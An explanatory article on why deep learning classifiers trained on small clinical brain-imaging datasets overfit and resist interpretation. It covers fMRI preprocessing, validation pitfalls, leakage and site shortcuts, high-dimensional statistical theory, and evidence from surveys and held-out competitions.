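# Overfitting and limited interpretability in deep learning on small clinical brain-imaging datasets

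## How patients are classified from brain scans

Brain-scan classification uses a statistical model to sort people into diagnostic groups, most often patients and healthy controls, based on images of their brains. Much recent work uses deep learning, in which researchers fit a neural network (a function made of many layers of simple, adjustable steps) to scans with known diagnoses. The images usually come from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Structural MRI shows anatomy, while functional MRI (fMRI) tracks brain activity over several minutes. Researchers have tried the approach on conditions including autism, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), schizophrenia, depression and Alzheimer's disease.

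Classifying patients from brain scans is most appealing in psychiatry, where clinicians diagnose from symptoms and have no biological test to confirm most of their diagnoses. Older imaging research compared the average patient with the average control, so it provided little information about any one person. A classifier makes a prediction for each individual. But most datasets contain few people, so a flexible model can fit chance patterns in the sample, and it is hard to find out what a trained network responds to. A high published accuracy may reflect the disease, the scanner, the way the researchers split the data, or luck.

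### From scan to connectivity matrix

fMRI does not record nerve cells directly. It measures changes in blood oxygenation and blood flow that follow neural activity, as Eitel, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of deep neural networks in neuroimaging-based psychiatric research*, explain. In task fMRI the person does something in the scanner, such as looking at emotional faces. In resting-state fMRI the person lies still with no task, and the interest is in how activity in different regions rises and falls together.

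The scanner divides the head into small cubes called voxels and records one value per voxel every second or two. Each complete pass over the head is called a volume. According to *Visualizing functional network connectivity differences using an explainable machine-learning method*, scans in the schizophrenia dataset FBIRN (Function Biomedical Informatics Research Network) have 32 slices of 64 by 64 voxels, and the scanner took 162 volumes, one every two seconds. That makes 131,072 voxels and about 21 million values per person in less than six minutes. Many of those voxels contain only air or skull.

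Researchers clean the data before modelling. Popov, Mahmood and colleagues (2024), in *A simple but tough-to-beat baseline for fMRI time-series classification*, corrected for head movement and for slight differences in when the scanner recorded each slice. They then warped every brain to a common template, resampled it to 3 mm voxels and blurred it slightly. Barbano and Wassermann (2026), in *BrainPFN*, went further by also discarding volumes in which the head had moved more than half a millimetre, subtracting signal that tracked motion, and keeping only slow fluctuations between 0.01 and 0.1 Hz. Laboratories make these choices differently, which changes the data the model receives.

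Next, the researcher uses an atlas to assign each voxel to a brain region, called a parcel, and shrinks the data by averaging each parcel's voxels into one signal. The widely used Schaefer atlas comes in several resolutions. With the 400-parcel version, an FBIRN scan becomes 400 time series of 162 points each.

Finally, the researcher computes the correlation over time between every pair of parcels. For parcels *i* and *j* with signals *x_i*(*t*) and *x_j*(*t*), whose averages over time are *m_i* and *m_j*, the Pearson correlation is

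r_ij = Σ_t (x_i(t) − m_i)(x_j(t) − m_j) / √[ Σ_t (x_i(t) − m_i)² · Σ_t (x_j(t) − m_j)² ].

Each correlation runs from −1 to 1. The table of all these values is the person's functional connectivity matrix. It is symmetric and its diagonal is always 1, so only the 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 correlations on one side of the diagonal carry information.

| Stage | Shape for one FBIRN scan | Numbers per person |
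|---|---|---|
| Raw scan | 64 × 64 × 32 voxels × 162 volumes | 21,233,664 |
| Parcel time series | 400 parcels × 162 volumes | 64,800 |
| Connectivity matrix | one triangle of 400 × 400 | 79,800 |

The last step produces more numbers than it takes in but adds no information. The number of correlations also depends heavily on the atlas. An atlas with 200 parcels gives 19,900 correlations, while the 53 brain networks that Popov and colleagues extracted in part of their work give only 1,378.

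### Linear classifiers, end-to-end networks and pretrained models

The simplest common classifier is logistic regression on the connectivity matrix. It multiplies each of the 79,800 correlations by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum *s* into a probability of being a patient, 1 / (1 + e^(−s)). Training means choosing weights that give patients high probabilities and controls low ones. The researcher decides in advance that correlations between parcels are the features that matter.

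An end-to-end model, by contrast, learns its own features from scans or time series. The argument for this is that hand-chosen features reflect existing theories of a disease and may miss part of it. Designs vary widely. SwiFT, one of the networks that Popov and colleagues tested, takes in whole volumes without dividing them into parcels. Their own network, meanMLP, is much simpler. It applies the same two-layer network to the parcel values at each time point and averages the outputs over the scan. Like a correlation matrix, its output does not depend on the order of the time points.

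An end-to-end model can be smaller than logistic regression on the full matrix. With 400 parcels and 64 hidden units, meanMLP has about 26,000 adjustable weights, a third as many as the logistic regression. But Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2021) noted in *Challenges for cognitive decoding using deep learning methods* that leading deep learning models could have many hundreds of millions.

Published comparisons differ on which approach classifies better. Popov and colleagues found that logistic regression on connectivity matched or beat more complex recent models. In *Moving Beyond Functional Connectivity* (2026), general-purpose time-series networks outperformed classifiers that use correlation matrices.

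Researchers try to compensate for the shortage of patients by using foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on many unlabelled scans and then reused for other tasks. In pretraining, a network may learn, for example, to fill in hidden parts of each scan. It then represents each new scan as a list of numbers called an embedding. Barbano and Wassermann compared BrainPFN, their own pretrained model for predicting behavioural scores, with three such networks. Brain-JEPA represents each person with 768 numbers, BrainMass with 800 and Brain-Semantoks with 1,536.

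Researchers usually freeze the pretrained network and train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the embeddings as input. If the probe can predict diagnosis, the embeddings contain information related to diagnosis. Researchers can also train a probe to predict age or which scanner took the image. The pretrained network reduces the input from tens of thousands of numbers to around a thousand, which is still far more than the number of patients in a typical study.

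### Small cohorts and shared datasets

Barbano and Wassermann counted the participants in roughly 1,000 datasets from OpenNeuro, a public repository of brain-imaging data. Each dataset included fMRI from at least five people, and about 90% had fewer than 100 participants. The count covers all kinds of fMRI research, not only clinical studies, so it is an indirect guide to the size of patient cohorts. But a clinical study of 80 people may have only 40 patients, and the researcher must set some of them aside for testing. When there are more measurements per person than people in the training set, a model can fit the training labels perfectly even if they are random.

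To get larger samples, research groups have pooled scans from several hospitals and universities. Three of these collections recur throughout the literature.

The first release of the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE I, 2012) contains 1,112 datasets from 17 sites, 539 from people with autism and 573 from controls. A second release roughly doubled the total.

ADHD-200 covers children and young people aged 7 to 21. Eight sites supplied 776 training datasets (491 controls and 285 people with ADHD), and the consortium released another 197 without diagnoses for a public competition (*The ADHD-200 Consortium*, 2012).

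FBIRN has 151 people with schizophrenia and 160 controls from seven sites.

Some sites contribute few people to pooled datasets. The California Institute of Technology contributed 38 people to ABIDE, and Carnegie Mellon University contributed 27. Quality checks can reduce these numbers further. After such checks, the sample in *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* has 172 people from New York University and 11 from Carnegie Mellon.

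The sites also used different scanners and settings. In ADHD-200, magnet strength ranges from 1.5 to 3 tesla, the time between volumes from 1.5 to 2.5 seconds and voxel width from 3.0 to 3.8 mm, according to *Four-Source Voxel-Level 3D-CNN With Hierarchical Feature Fusion of rs-fMRI and sMRI Derivatives*. Site effects are differences between scans that come from where and how a centre acquired them, or from whom it recruited. Pooling data across sites therefore increases the sample size but adds a new source of variation.

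### Measuring performance

A classifier's score on the people whose scans it was trained on is a poor measure of how well it will classify new people, because a flexible model can memorise its training data. Researchers therefore divide the data into three sets. They fit the model's weights on the training set and use the validation set to choose among versions of the model, such as those with more or fewer layers. They hold back the test set until the end, then use it to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new people. They cannot use the validation score for this estimate because they chose the model for scoring well on that set.

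In a study of 60 people, a single test set might hold 12, too few for a stable estimate. The standard remedy is cross-validation. The researcher splits the data into, say, five equal folds, trains on four and tests on the fifth, repeats this until each fold has been tested once, and reports the average result. If the researcher also has to choose between versions of the model, they should use nested cross-validation, which runs a second round of cross-validation inside each training portion. In datasets pooled from several hospitals, each hospital can be a fold, so that the model is always tested on a hospital it wasn't trained on.

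Whatever the scheme, the split should be a subject-level split, which keeps all of one person's scans on the same side.

Accuracy, the share of people the model labels correctly, is the most common measure, but a useless model can still score well on it. In the ADHD-200 training data, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right 63% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity, the share of patients identified as patients, and specificity, the share of controls identified as controls. The rule that calls everyone healthy has 0% sensitivity and 100% specificity, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as coin-flipping. The team that won the ADHD-200 diagnosis contest correctly classified 94% of controls but only 21% of ADHD cases, for a balanced accuracy of 57.5%.

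Both measures depend on a cut-off, usually a probability of 0.5, above which the model classifies someone as a patient, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, curve) does not. The ROC curve plots sensitivity against the share of controls wrongly classified as patients as the cut-off varies. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A model can have a good AUC and still perform badly at the cut-off a clinic would use.

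### Four faults behind misleading results

Critics of this literature often say "overfitting" when they mean a different problem. At least four things can go wrong, and they have different remedies. A hypothetical study with 20 patients and 20 controls can illustrate them.

A network overfits when it learns peculiarities of the training data that do not recur in new people. For example, if several patients in the training set moved their heads in a similar way, the network can use traces of that movement to label them correctly. It can then reach 100% accuracy on the training set and do no better than chance on anyone else. An overfitted network would score low on a sound test, so overfitting alone does not explain a high test accuracy.

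A small test set gives a noisy accuracy estimate, whatever the quality of the model. If the researcher tests on 20 of the 40 people, a classifier that guesses at random will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time. If 17 teams each tested such a classifier, on average one would report an accuracy of 70% or better. The errors go in both directions, but journals and authors have more reason to publish the overestimates. Testing on more people makes the errors smaller.

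Leakage is any route by which information about the test data reaches the model before the test. Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of data leakage on connectome-based machine learning models*, describe it as an unintended breach of the separation between training and test data. Suppose each of the 40 people had two scans and the researcher divided the 80 scans at random between the training and test sets. Many people would then have one scan in each set, and a network could score well by recognising individuals whose diagnosis it had been given in training. A subject-level split, which keeps both of a person's scans in the same set, would fix this, but adding more people and still dividing the scans at random would not. Leakage can also be less direct, as when a researcher tries 50 networks and reports the one with the best test score.

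A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the disease signal. It can go undetected even when the test set is large and no training data has leaked into it. Shortcuts can arise when sites supply different proportions of patients and controls. The ADHD-200 organisers' table of contributing sites lists 61 controls and no patients from Washington University, but 99 controls and 123 patients from New York University. A rule that ignores the brain and labels everyone from New York University and the NeuroIMAGE site a patient, and everyone else healthy, has a balanced accuracy of 60% on the people in that table. The contest winner scored 57.5%, though on a different group of people. A network that can tell scanners apart could learn much the same rule from the images. Sex could also be a shortcut, since 79% of the ADHD group in the training data were male, against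 53% of controls. To detect a shortcut, researchers have to test the model on data where the feature no longer predicts the diagnosis in the same way, for example at a new hospital with its own patients and controls.

### What limited interpretability means

Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2023), in *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, distinguish interpretability from explainability, which many authors treat as the same thing. An interpretable model is designed to be understood without extra tools. Explainability is a fallback for models that aren't interpretable. Researchers apply a second method afterwards to try to show why the model gave its answer.

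Logistic regression on a connectivity matrix is fairly easy to interpret, because each weight belongs to a named pair of parcels and it is possible to calculate how much that pair added to the score. The weights still need careful reading. Many correlations rise and fall together across people, so weight can shift from one pair to another with little effect on the predictions. In a deep network, each input passes through layers of nonlinear steps and mixes with the others, so its contribution depends on the rest of the scan. Every step of the calculation is visible, but nobody can summarise it as a list of brain connections and their importance.

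The usual substitute is a saliency map, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. Some methods compute how the output would respond to small changes in each input value. Others pass the output score backwards through the network and divide it among the inputs. A third kind covers part of the scan and records how the prediction changes. Rahman and colleagues warn that the results can depend on the network's architecture and random starting weights, that different methods disagree, and that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate the maps.

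Testing whether an explanation is faithful provides a partial check. Thomas and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it captures the model's actual decision process, in which case removing the features it ranks highest should make the predictions clearly worse. But a faithful map can still highlight regions that the disease doesn't affect. If a network relies on head movement that blurs the signal near the front of the brain, a faithful map will highlight that area, and a reader who expects the disease to affect frontal regions may take the map as confirmation.

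## Theory: why a few dozen patients let a network fit noise

When a study has more measurements per person than people, a model can fit even random labels perfectly. Part of the mathematics that explains this is older than deep learning. But a model that fits its training data perfectly can still predict new cases well under some conditions, so it matters whether small clinical studies meet those conditions.

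### Counting the labellings that a flat boundary can produce

Each person can be pictured as a point in a space with one axis per feature. A linear classifier such as logistic regression separates patients from controls with a flat boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three and a hyperplane for more. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many of the possible ways of dividing *n* people into two groups such a boundary can produce. For *d* features the number is

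C(n, d) = 2 Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} (n−1 choose i).

The formula applies to boundaries that pass through the origin. A boundary without this restriction counts as having one extra feature. The points must also be in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent. Roughly, this means that no person's scan is an exact weighted sum of a few other people's scans.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one person at a time. If some boundary that produces a given labelling of the first *n* people can also pass through the new person's point, a tiny shift puts that person in either group, so the labelling gives two new ones. Otherwise it gives one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so C(n, d−1) labellings count twice. Hence C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating this step gives the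 formula.

For four people and two features, a line that can sit anywhere has *d* = 3 and can produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. For 40 people and the 79,800 features of a 400-parcel connectivity matrix, the sum includes every term and gives all 2^40 possible labellings, or about 1.1 trillion. A flat boundary can therefore reproduce the true diagnoses without error, but it can do the same for any other labelling, and nearly all of those are meaningless. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the model has learned a meaningful pattern.

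The number of possible labellings drops quickly when there are fewer features than people. With 20 features, a boundary through the origin can produce exactly half of the labellings of 40 people, and with 10 features, only about one in 1,900. A perfect fit with 10 features would therefore be informative, provided the researcher chose the features without looking at the diagnoses.

Real scans are not scattered evenly through the space. Sripada, Angstadt and colleagues (2019), in *Basic Units of Inter-Individual Variation in Resting State Connectomes*, found that about 50 to 150 components account for a sizable portion of the differences between people's connectivity matrices. Cover's original count ignores such structure. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, extended the count and showed that it depends on the number of dimensions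 the data span, which can be far smaller than the number of features. This doesn't help a study of 40 people. If their matrices lay entirely within 50 dimensions, and in general position there, a flat boundary could still produce all 2^40 labellings. With 100 people in the same 50 dimensions, it could produce only half of the 2^100 possible labellings.

Häberle and Bölcskei also revisit Cover's question of whether two boundaries can both separate the training data yet put a new person on opposite sides. For a random separable labelling and points in general position, the probability that this is possible is C(n, d−1) / C(n, d). With 40 people and 79,800 features, it is exactly 1. For large *d*, it stays near 1 until there are twice as many people as features, which here would take about 160,000 people. The training data alone therefore don't determine the prediction, which also depends on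 which of the many perfect boundaries the training procedure finds. Some of these boundaries may be much better than others.

### Chance correlations with the diagnosis

Having many features also makes it easy to find one that looks like a marker of the disease. *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013) uses the term "spurious correlation" for cases where variables that are really uncorrelated are highly correlated in a sample.

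Suppose a study has 20 patients and 20 controls, and all 79,800 features are normally distributed noise, independent of the diagnosis and of one another. The squared correlation between any one feature and the diagnosis then follows a Beta(1/2, (n−2)/2) distribution, where n is the number of people. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) starts from this standard result. For 40 people, the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.16, and about one feature in 23,000 has a correlation stronger than 0.6 in either direction. Among 79,800 features, three or four will have a correlation this strong on average. The strongest correlation has a median of 0.64 and lies between 0.60 and 0.70 nine times out of ten.

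A correlation of 0.64 means the two groups' averages are about 1.6 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them would label roughly four in five of these 40 people correctly, but it would do no better than chance on new people.

Connectivity features are not independent, since correlations that share a parcel tend to move together. Dependence lowers the strongest chance correlation, but often not by much. If the 79,800 features consisted of 1,000 groups of identical copies, the median would fall from 0.64 to about 0.51, and with 100 groups to about 0.42. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, derived an approximate ceiling that holds for large numbers of features however they depend on one another:

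√(1 − d^(−2/(n−2))).

The ceiling for this example is 0.67. The proof assumes a normally distributed outcome, so the ceiling is only a guide for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Fan, Shao and Zhou (*Are Discoveries Spurious?*, 2015) simulated 1,000 noise features, first independent and then with half of them correlated at 0.8 with one another. The distribution of the strongest chance correlation changed, but not by much.

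Chance fits improve further when a model combines several features. In a genetics example with 90 people and 47,292 measurements of gene activity, Fan and colleagues predicted the activity of one gene from the others using the lasso, a linear method with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. They chose the strength of the penalty by ten-fold cross-validation, which left 25 measurements in the model. A model refitted on these 25 had a correlation of 0.92 with the observed values. They then estimated how well the best set of noise features would fit, and the median correlation was already 0.99 with only 23 features. When they strengthened the penalty, only models with two or three measurements beat this chance benchmark. The benchmark is demanding because it assumes a search for the best possible set, which the lasso doesn't carry out. The other genes may therefore still be related to the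 outcome, but the correlation of 0.92 is not evidence that they are.

### Why more samples per person do not add people

Cutting each scan into many slices or time windows increases the number of training examples without adding patients. Forty people with 1,000 windows each supply 40,000 examples, but the windows from each brain resemble one another and carry the same diagnosis.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how little this adds. Let *n* be the number of people, *m* the number of samples from each, and ρ the correlation between two samples from the same person. If we average a measurement over all *nm* samples, the average is as precise as one from

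n_eff = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent samples. For 40 people, 1,000 windows each and ρ = 0.9, this is 40,000 / 900.1, or about 44. Cutting the scans into ever more windows cannot raise the figure above n/ρ, which is also about 44. If ρ were 0.5 the 40,000 windows would be worth about 80 independent samples.

Extra windows help measure each person more accurately, as a longer scan does, but they add no information about how patients in general differ from controls beyond what those 40 people can provide. The formula also overstates the information available to a classifier, because it describes the precision of an average and ignores the labels, and a network trained on 40,000 windows still has only 40 independent diagnoses to learn from.

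The same dependence makes testing unreliable unless the researcher splits the data by subject. Koppe, Meyer-Lindenberg and Durstewitz (2020) point out in *Deep learning for small and big data in psychiatry* that a segment held out from a time series is highly correlated with the segments next to it.

### Bias and variance

The classical explanation of overfitting imagines repeating a study many times, each time with a different 40 people. Each repetition produces a slightly different fitted model. For a numerical outcome *y*, such as a symptom score, the expected squared error for a new person with features *x* splits into three parts:

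E[(y − f̂(x))²] = (f(x) − E[f̂(x)])² + Var[f̂(x)] + σ².

Here *f* is the true relationship and *f̂* is the fitted model. The first term is the squared bias, the squared gap between *f* and the average of the fitted models. The second is the variance, which measures how much the fitted models differ from one repetition to the next. The last, σ², is noise that no model can predict.

A very simple model has high bias because it cannot represent a complicated relationship, but its variance is low. A flexible network has low bias and high variance because it fits the peculiarities of whichever 40 people are in the study. Koppe and colleagues explain that a larger sample reduces the variance, so the best balance shifts towards more complex models. The same reasoning favours simple models in small samples. Koppe and colleagues also caution that complexity is hard to measure, since two models with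 the same number of weights can differ in the range of functions they can represent.

### When a perfect fit can still predict well

Under classical theory, a network that perfectly fits 40 noisy diagnoses should predict poorly for new patients. Experiments on much larger datasets have shown that a perfect fit to noisy data does not always lead to poor predictions.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on 50,000 photographs whose labels they had replaced with random ones. The networks reached perfect training accuracy, although the labels had no relation to the images. The same networks also fitted the correct labels perfectly, and then recognised new photographs well, so the ability to memorise noise does not by itself explain when a network will fail on new data. Fitting random labels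 was surprising with 50,000 images, but Cover's count had implied half a century earlier that a linear classifier could do so with 40 people and 79,800 features.

Later research has concentrated on which of the many perfect fits training finds. One result is double descent, in which test error falls as a model grows, rises to a peak around the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. Koppe and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the second fall occurs only with a term that steers training towards smoother solutions. But an explicit penalty isn't always necessary. In linear regression, gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps) finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights if it starts from zero.

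Linear regression with independent, normally distributed features is simple enough to calculate exactly. The table shows the results of the standard formulas for 40 people, using the solution with the smallest weights when several fit perfectly. It gives the variance as a multiple of the noise variance σ², and the share of the true relationship that the model recovers on average.

| Features | Variance, in multiples of σ² | Share of true relationship recovered |
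|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 100% |
| 30 | 3.3 | 100% |
| 38 | 38 | 100% |
| 42 | 40 | 95% |
| 400 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 79,800 | 0.0005 | 0.05% |

With about 40 features, the model has just enough freedom to fit all 40 people, and doing so can take very large weights. Reducing the data to about as many features as people and then fitting without a penalty is therefore a poor strategy. With 79,800 features, both the variance and the signal have almost vanished. The model fits all 40 people exactly and predicts nearly the same value for everybody else.

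Benign overfitting is the stronger claim that a model can fit noisy training data perfectly and still predict almost as well as possible. Bartlett, Long and colleagues worked out when this happens in *Benign overfitting in linear regression* (2020). Most of the variation between people should lie in a few independent directions in the data, far fewer than the number of people. The rest should be spread thinly over far more directions than there are people. The model can then learn the relationship from the few strong directions, while the noise it has fitted is scattered over the many weak ones and barely affects new predictions. Independent features of equal variance do not meet these conditions because they have no strong directions, which is why the results in the last row of the table are so poor.

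For diagnosis, a rough calculation shows how strong the signal has to be. Take 79,800 independent features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier that weights each feature by the difference it observes between the two groups. In so many dimensions this classifier nearly always separates the training data perfectly. Its accuracy on new people is approximately

Φ( S / √(S + d/n) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *S* adds up, over all features, the square of half the true difference between the groups. In this table, every feature that truly differs does so by half a standard deviation.

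| Features that truly differ | People in training set | Training accuracy | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 100% | 56% |
| 500 | 40 | 100% | 76% |
| 2,000 | 40 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 4,000 | 100% | 89% |

In the first row, the disease alters 100 features, and a classifier built with knowledge of which ones would be right 99% of the time, but the one trained on 40 people is barely more accurate than guessing. In the third row, overfitting is benign only because the total signal is very large. Real connectivity features overlap, so 2,000 altered correlations would carry much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

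Weak disease effects in a few dozen patients are unlikely to meet these conditions. The important directions should be far fewer than the people, but the 50 to 150 components that Sripada and colleagues identified outnumber the people in a study of 40. The useful differences also may not lie in the directions with the highest variance. Borovykh, Weissenbacher and colleagues (2026) found in *A low-variance subspace underlies individual differences in resting state fMRI* that highly reliable differences between people occupy a small set of low-variance directions. They studied individual differences in general rather than disease. If disease effects are similar, a smallest-weight fit will tend to miss them because it relies most on high-variance directions.

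Mallinar, Simon and colleagues argued in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) that networks trained to fit noisy labels exactly usually perform clearly worse than the best possible predictor but better than chance. This matters in psychiatry, where some of the diagnoses used as labels will be wrong. Thomas and colleagues credit much of deep learning's success to models with far more weights than training examples, but stress that performance also depends strongly on the amount of data, which is small in fMRI studies.

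### Limiting the fit

Regularisation is the general name for methods that restrict how closely a model can follow its training data. The most common is a weight penalty. Instead of minimising the training error alone, the researcher minimises

training error + α Σ_j w_j²,

where the *w_j* are the model's weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. A weight now has to improve the fit enough to justify its size. For logistic regression on separable data some such limit is essential. Without it, training can always reduce the error a little more by enlarging all the weights, and the predicted probabilities for the training set drift towards 0 and 1.

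In linear regression, with suitable scaling, a ridge penalty of strength α multiplies the fit along a direction of variance *v* by v / (v + α). With α = 1, a direction of variance 9 keeps 90% of its fit and one of variance 0.1 keeps 9%. This removes a lot of noise, because estimates along low-variance directions are unreliable in a small sample, but it would also remove a disease effect in those directions.

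Early stopping ends training before the fit is perfect, usually when the error on a validation set stops falling. In linear regression it has much the same effect as a weight penalty. After *t* steps of size η, gradient descent has completed a fraction 1 − (1 − ηv)^t of the fit along each direction. It therefore learns the strong directions, those with large v, first and would reach the weak ones only later.

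A smaller network can represent fewer functions, but only a tiny one would be unable to memorise the labels of 40 people. The 2017 paper on random labels proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of *n* distinct examples with *d* features. For 40 people described by 400 numbers each, that is 480 weights. The small network meanMLP has 26,000, so its size doesn't rule out memorisation, though training may not find a solution that memorises.

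All three methods require the researcher to choose a setting, and a small study provides little data for choosing it. If 8 of the 40 people form the validation set, the accuracy measured on them has a standard error of up to 18 percentage points, so a bad setting can easily score higher than a good one. Cross-validation uses the data better but can still keep many noise features. Fan and colleagues simulated 160 people and 400 features, of which only 4 affected the outcome. With a penalty chosen by ten-fold cross-validation, the lasso kept 35 features, including the 4 real ones and 31 that were noise. When they strengthened the penalty until the fit exceeded their chance benchmark, it kept 15, including the 4 real ones.

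### What theory leaves open about a particular dataset

Koppe and colleagues note that, except for the simplest statistical models, nobody can calculate the sample size needed for a given prediction error. A researcher with 40 scans therefore cannot calculate in advance how well a network will predict. The conditions for benign overfitting are no easier to check, because they depend on how variation is spread over all 79,800 directions, and 40 scans show variation in at most 39 of them. The conditions also depend on the true disease effect, which the study set out to discover.

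Most of the theory also assumes that new people come from the same population as the training sample and were scanned using the same procedures. Koppe and colleagues distinguish the error on such people from the error on people from a different setting, such as another clinic with different equipment or stricter inclusion criteria. The second error is often the one that matters to a hospital, and training data from a single setting give no reliable way to estimate it.

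The formulas also do not depend on what causes the difference between the groups. In the calculation above, *S* could come from the disease or from a shortcut such as the scanner. A scanner difference may even be more likely than the disease to allow benign overfitting, because it can shift thousands of features at once.

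## Surveys of published studies and competitions with hidden test data

Researchers have published hundreds of attempts to classify patients from brain scans. Several surveys have found that reported accuracy tends to fall as samples grow, even though more training data reduces a model's variance and should on average make classifiers more accurate. Competitions whose organisers withheld the test data have also produced much lower scores than small studies usually report.

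### Accuracy and sample size across studies

Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, plotted accuracy against sample size for structural MRI studies of schizophrenia. The highest accuracy was about 90% in studies with up to roughly 60 people per group, and it fell steadily in larger studies, to below 70% in those with more than 150 per group.

Neuhaus and Popescu found a similar tendency in three disorders. Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*, quote Neuhaus and Popescu's correlations between sample size and balanced accuracy. The last column of the table gives the square of each correlation, which is the share of the variation in accuracy associated with sample size.

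| Disorder | Total observations | Correlation | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 5,563 | −0.34 | 12% |
| Depression | 2,042 | −0.32 | 10% |
| ADHD | 8,084 | −0.43 | 18% |

Most of the variation therefore has other sources. Kambeitz, Cabral and colleagues (2018) point out in *Reply to: Sample Size, Model Robustness, and Classification Accuracy* that the depression result was also not statistically significant. Their own meta-analysis of depression studies estimated an accuracy of 77% and found no significant effect of sample size, although accuracy did vary with scan type and participants' age. They add that because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, a straight-line correlation only crudely describes how it changes with sample size.

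Quaak, van de Mortel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data*, found that deep learning classified schizophrenia better than autism, and autism better than ADHD. Pooling disorders in a survey could therefore make a difference in difficulty look like an effect of sample size, if the harder disorders also had the larger samples. Results also vary between small studies of the same disorder. Two of the autism studies in the review had about 40 participants each, but one reported an accuracy of 70% and the other 93%.

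The strongest evidence against a general inverse relation between sample size and classification performance comes from *A meta-analysis and systematic review of single vs. multimodal neuroimaging techniques* (Porter, Fei and colleagues, 2023), which found no significant effect of sample size across 93 studies of psychosis. The review included only studies that had used cross-validation or an external dataset, and it averaged the results of studies that shared a dataset. These rules may have removed some of the results that produce the trend in other surveys. The inverse relation is common enough to need an explanation, but it is modest and does not appear in every survey.

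### Two competitions

Competition organisers can withhold the test data, so entrants cannot adjust their models to it, and the organisers see poor results as well as good ones. In the 2018 Predictive Analytics Competition, about 170 entrants in 49 teams tried to distinguish people with depression from healthy controls, using structural MRI scans from a dataset of 2,240 people. Flint and colleagues report that accuracy on a large independent test set ranged from 60% to 65%, whereas many smaller studies had reported 80% or more. It is unlikely that all 49 teams missed an easily detectable difference.

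Even 60 to 65% may overstate how much the models learned about depression. The scans came from two German research projects with different proportions of patients. In the Münster project, 724 of 1,009 people had depression, compared with 582 of 1,231 in the other. A rule that called everyone from Münster depressed and everyone else healthy would be right for 61% of the 2,240 people. The organisers also told entrants which type of scanner had produced each image. Flint and colleagues found that differences in the mix of scanners had a negligible effect on their own model, but that does not show what information the 49 teams' models used.

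An international autism challenge, also held in 2018, gave better results and tested fMRI directly. Traut, Heuer and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Insights from an autism imaging biomarker challenge*. The organisers released data from 1,150 people, 549 of them with autism, and withheld data from another 967, 398 of them with autism. Competitors submitted code instead of predictions. A central server trained each model on the public data and ran the final version on the hidden data. The organisers received 589 submissions from 61 teams and afterwards combined the ten best models into one.

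| Input | Test data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| fMRI, anatomy, age and sex | Hidden set | 0.80 |
| fMRI only | Hidden set | 0.79 |
| Anatomy only (structural MRI) | Hidden set | 0.66 |
| Combined model | EU-AIMS, a separate European project | 0.72 |

The weak result for anatomy agrees with a larger structural MRI study. *Ensemble classification of autism spectrum disorder* used data from 1,833 people with autism and 1,838 without, and its best model had an AUC of 0.62 on held-out people.

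Part of the hidden test set came from ABIDE, which is public, so a team could have looked up some of the diagnoses. The rest came from unpublished scans at the Robert Debré Hospital in Paris. The models did slightly better on the hospital's participants than on those from ABIDE (a median AUC of 0.81, against 0.77), so there is no sign that anyone exploited the public records. The organisers also failed at first to notice that 56 of the hospital's participants were in ABIDE, but they removed these duplicates before calculating the results in the table.

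Traut and colleagues chose the ten models for their scores on the hidden set, which makes the AUC of 0.80 optimistic, though probably only slightly, because with 967 people the standard error is about 0.015. The fall to 0.72 on the EU-AIMS data is too large to be mainly chance. The organisers suspect that differences in IQ between the samples were responsible, but sex may also have contributed. In the hidden set, 88% of people with autism were male, against 68% of controls, so sex alone would give an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.54 in EU-AIMS. Adding age and sex as inputs raised the AUC by only 0.01, but the model may already have been inferring sex from the scans.

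An AUC of 0.80 on people whose data the competitors never received is good evidence that resting-state fMRI contains information related to an autism diagnosis, but it is well below the best published claims. Traut and colleagues cite a study by Bi and colleagues that reported more than 95% accuracy from 50 people with autism and 42 controls.

The organisers supplied a starting model based on logistic regression and an atlas of 39 regions. Simply switching to an atlas with 249 regions raised its AUC from 0.72 to 0.79, close to the best competitor's 0.80.

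### How often researchers test on an independent cohort

Outside competitions, the nearest equivalent to a hidden test set is an independent cohort, meaning people whom other researchers recruited and scanned separately. Recent reviews suggest that testing on such cohorts is still uncommon, although the reviews cover different kinds of data and vary in how they define independence.

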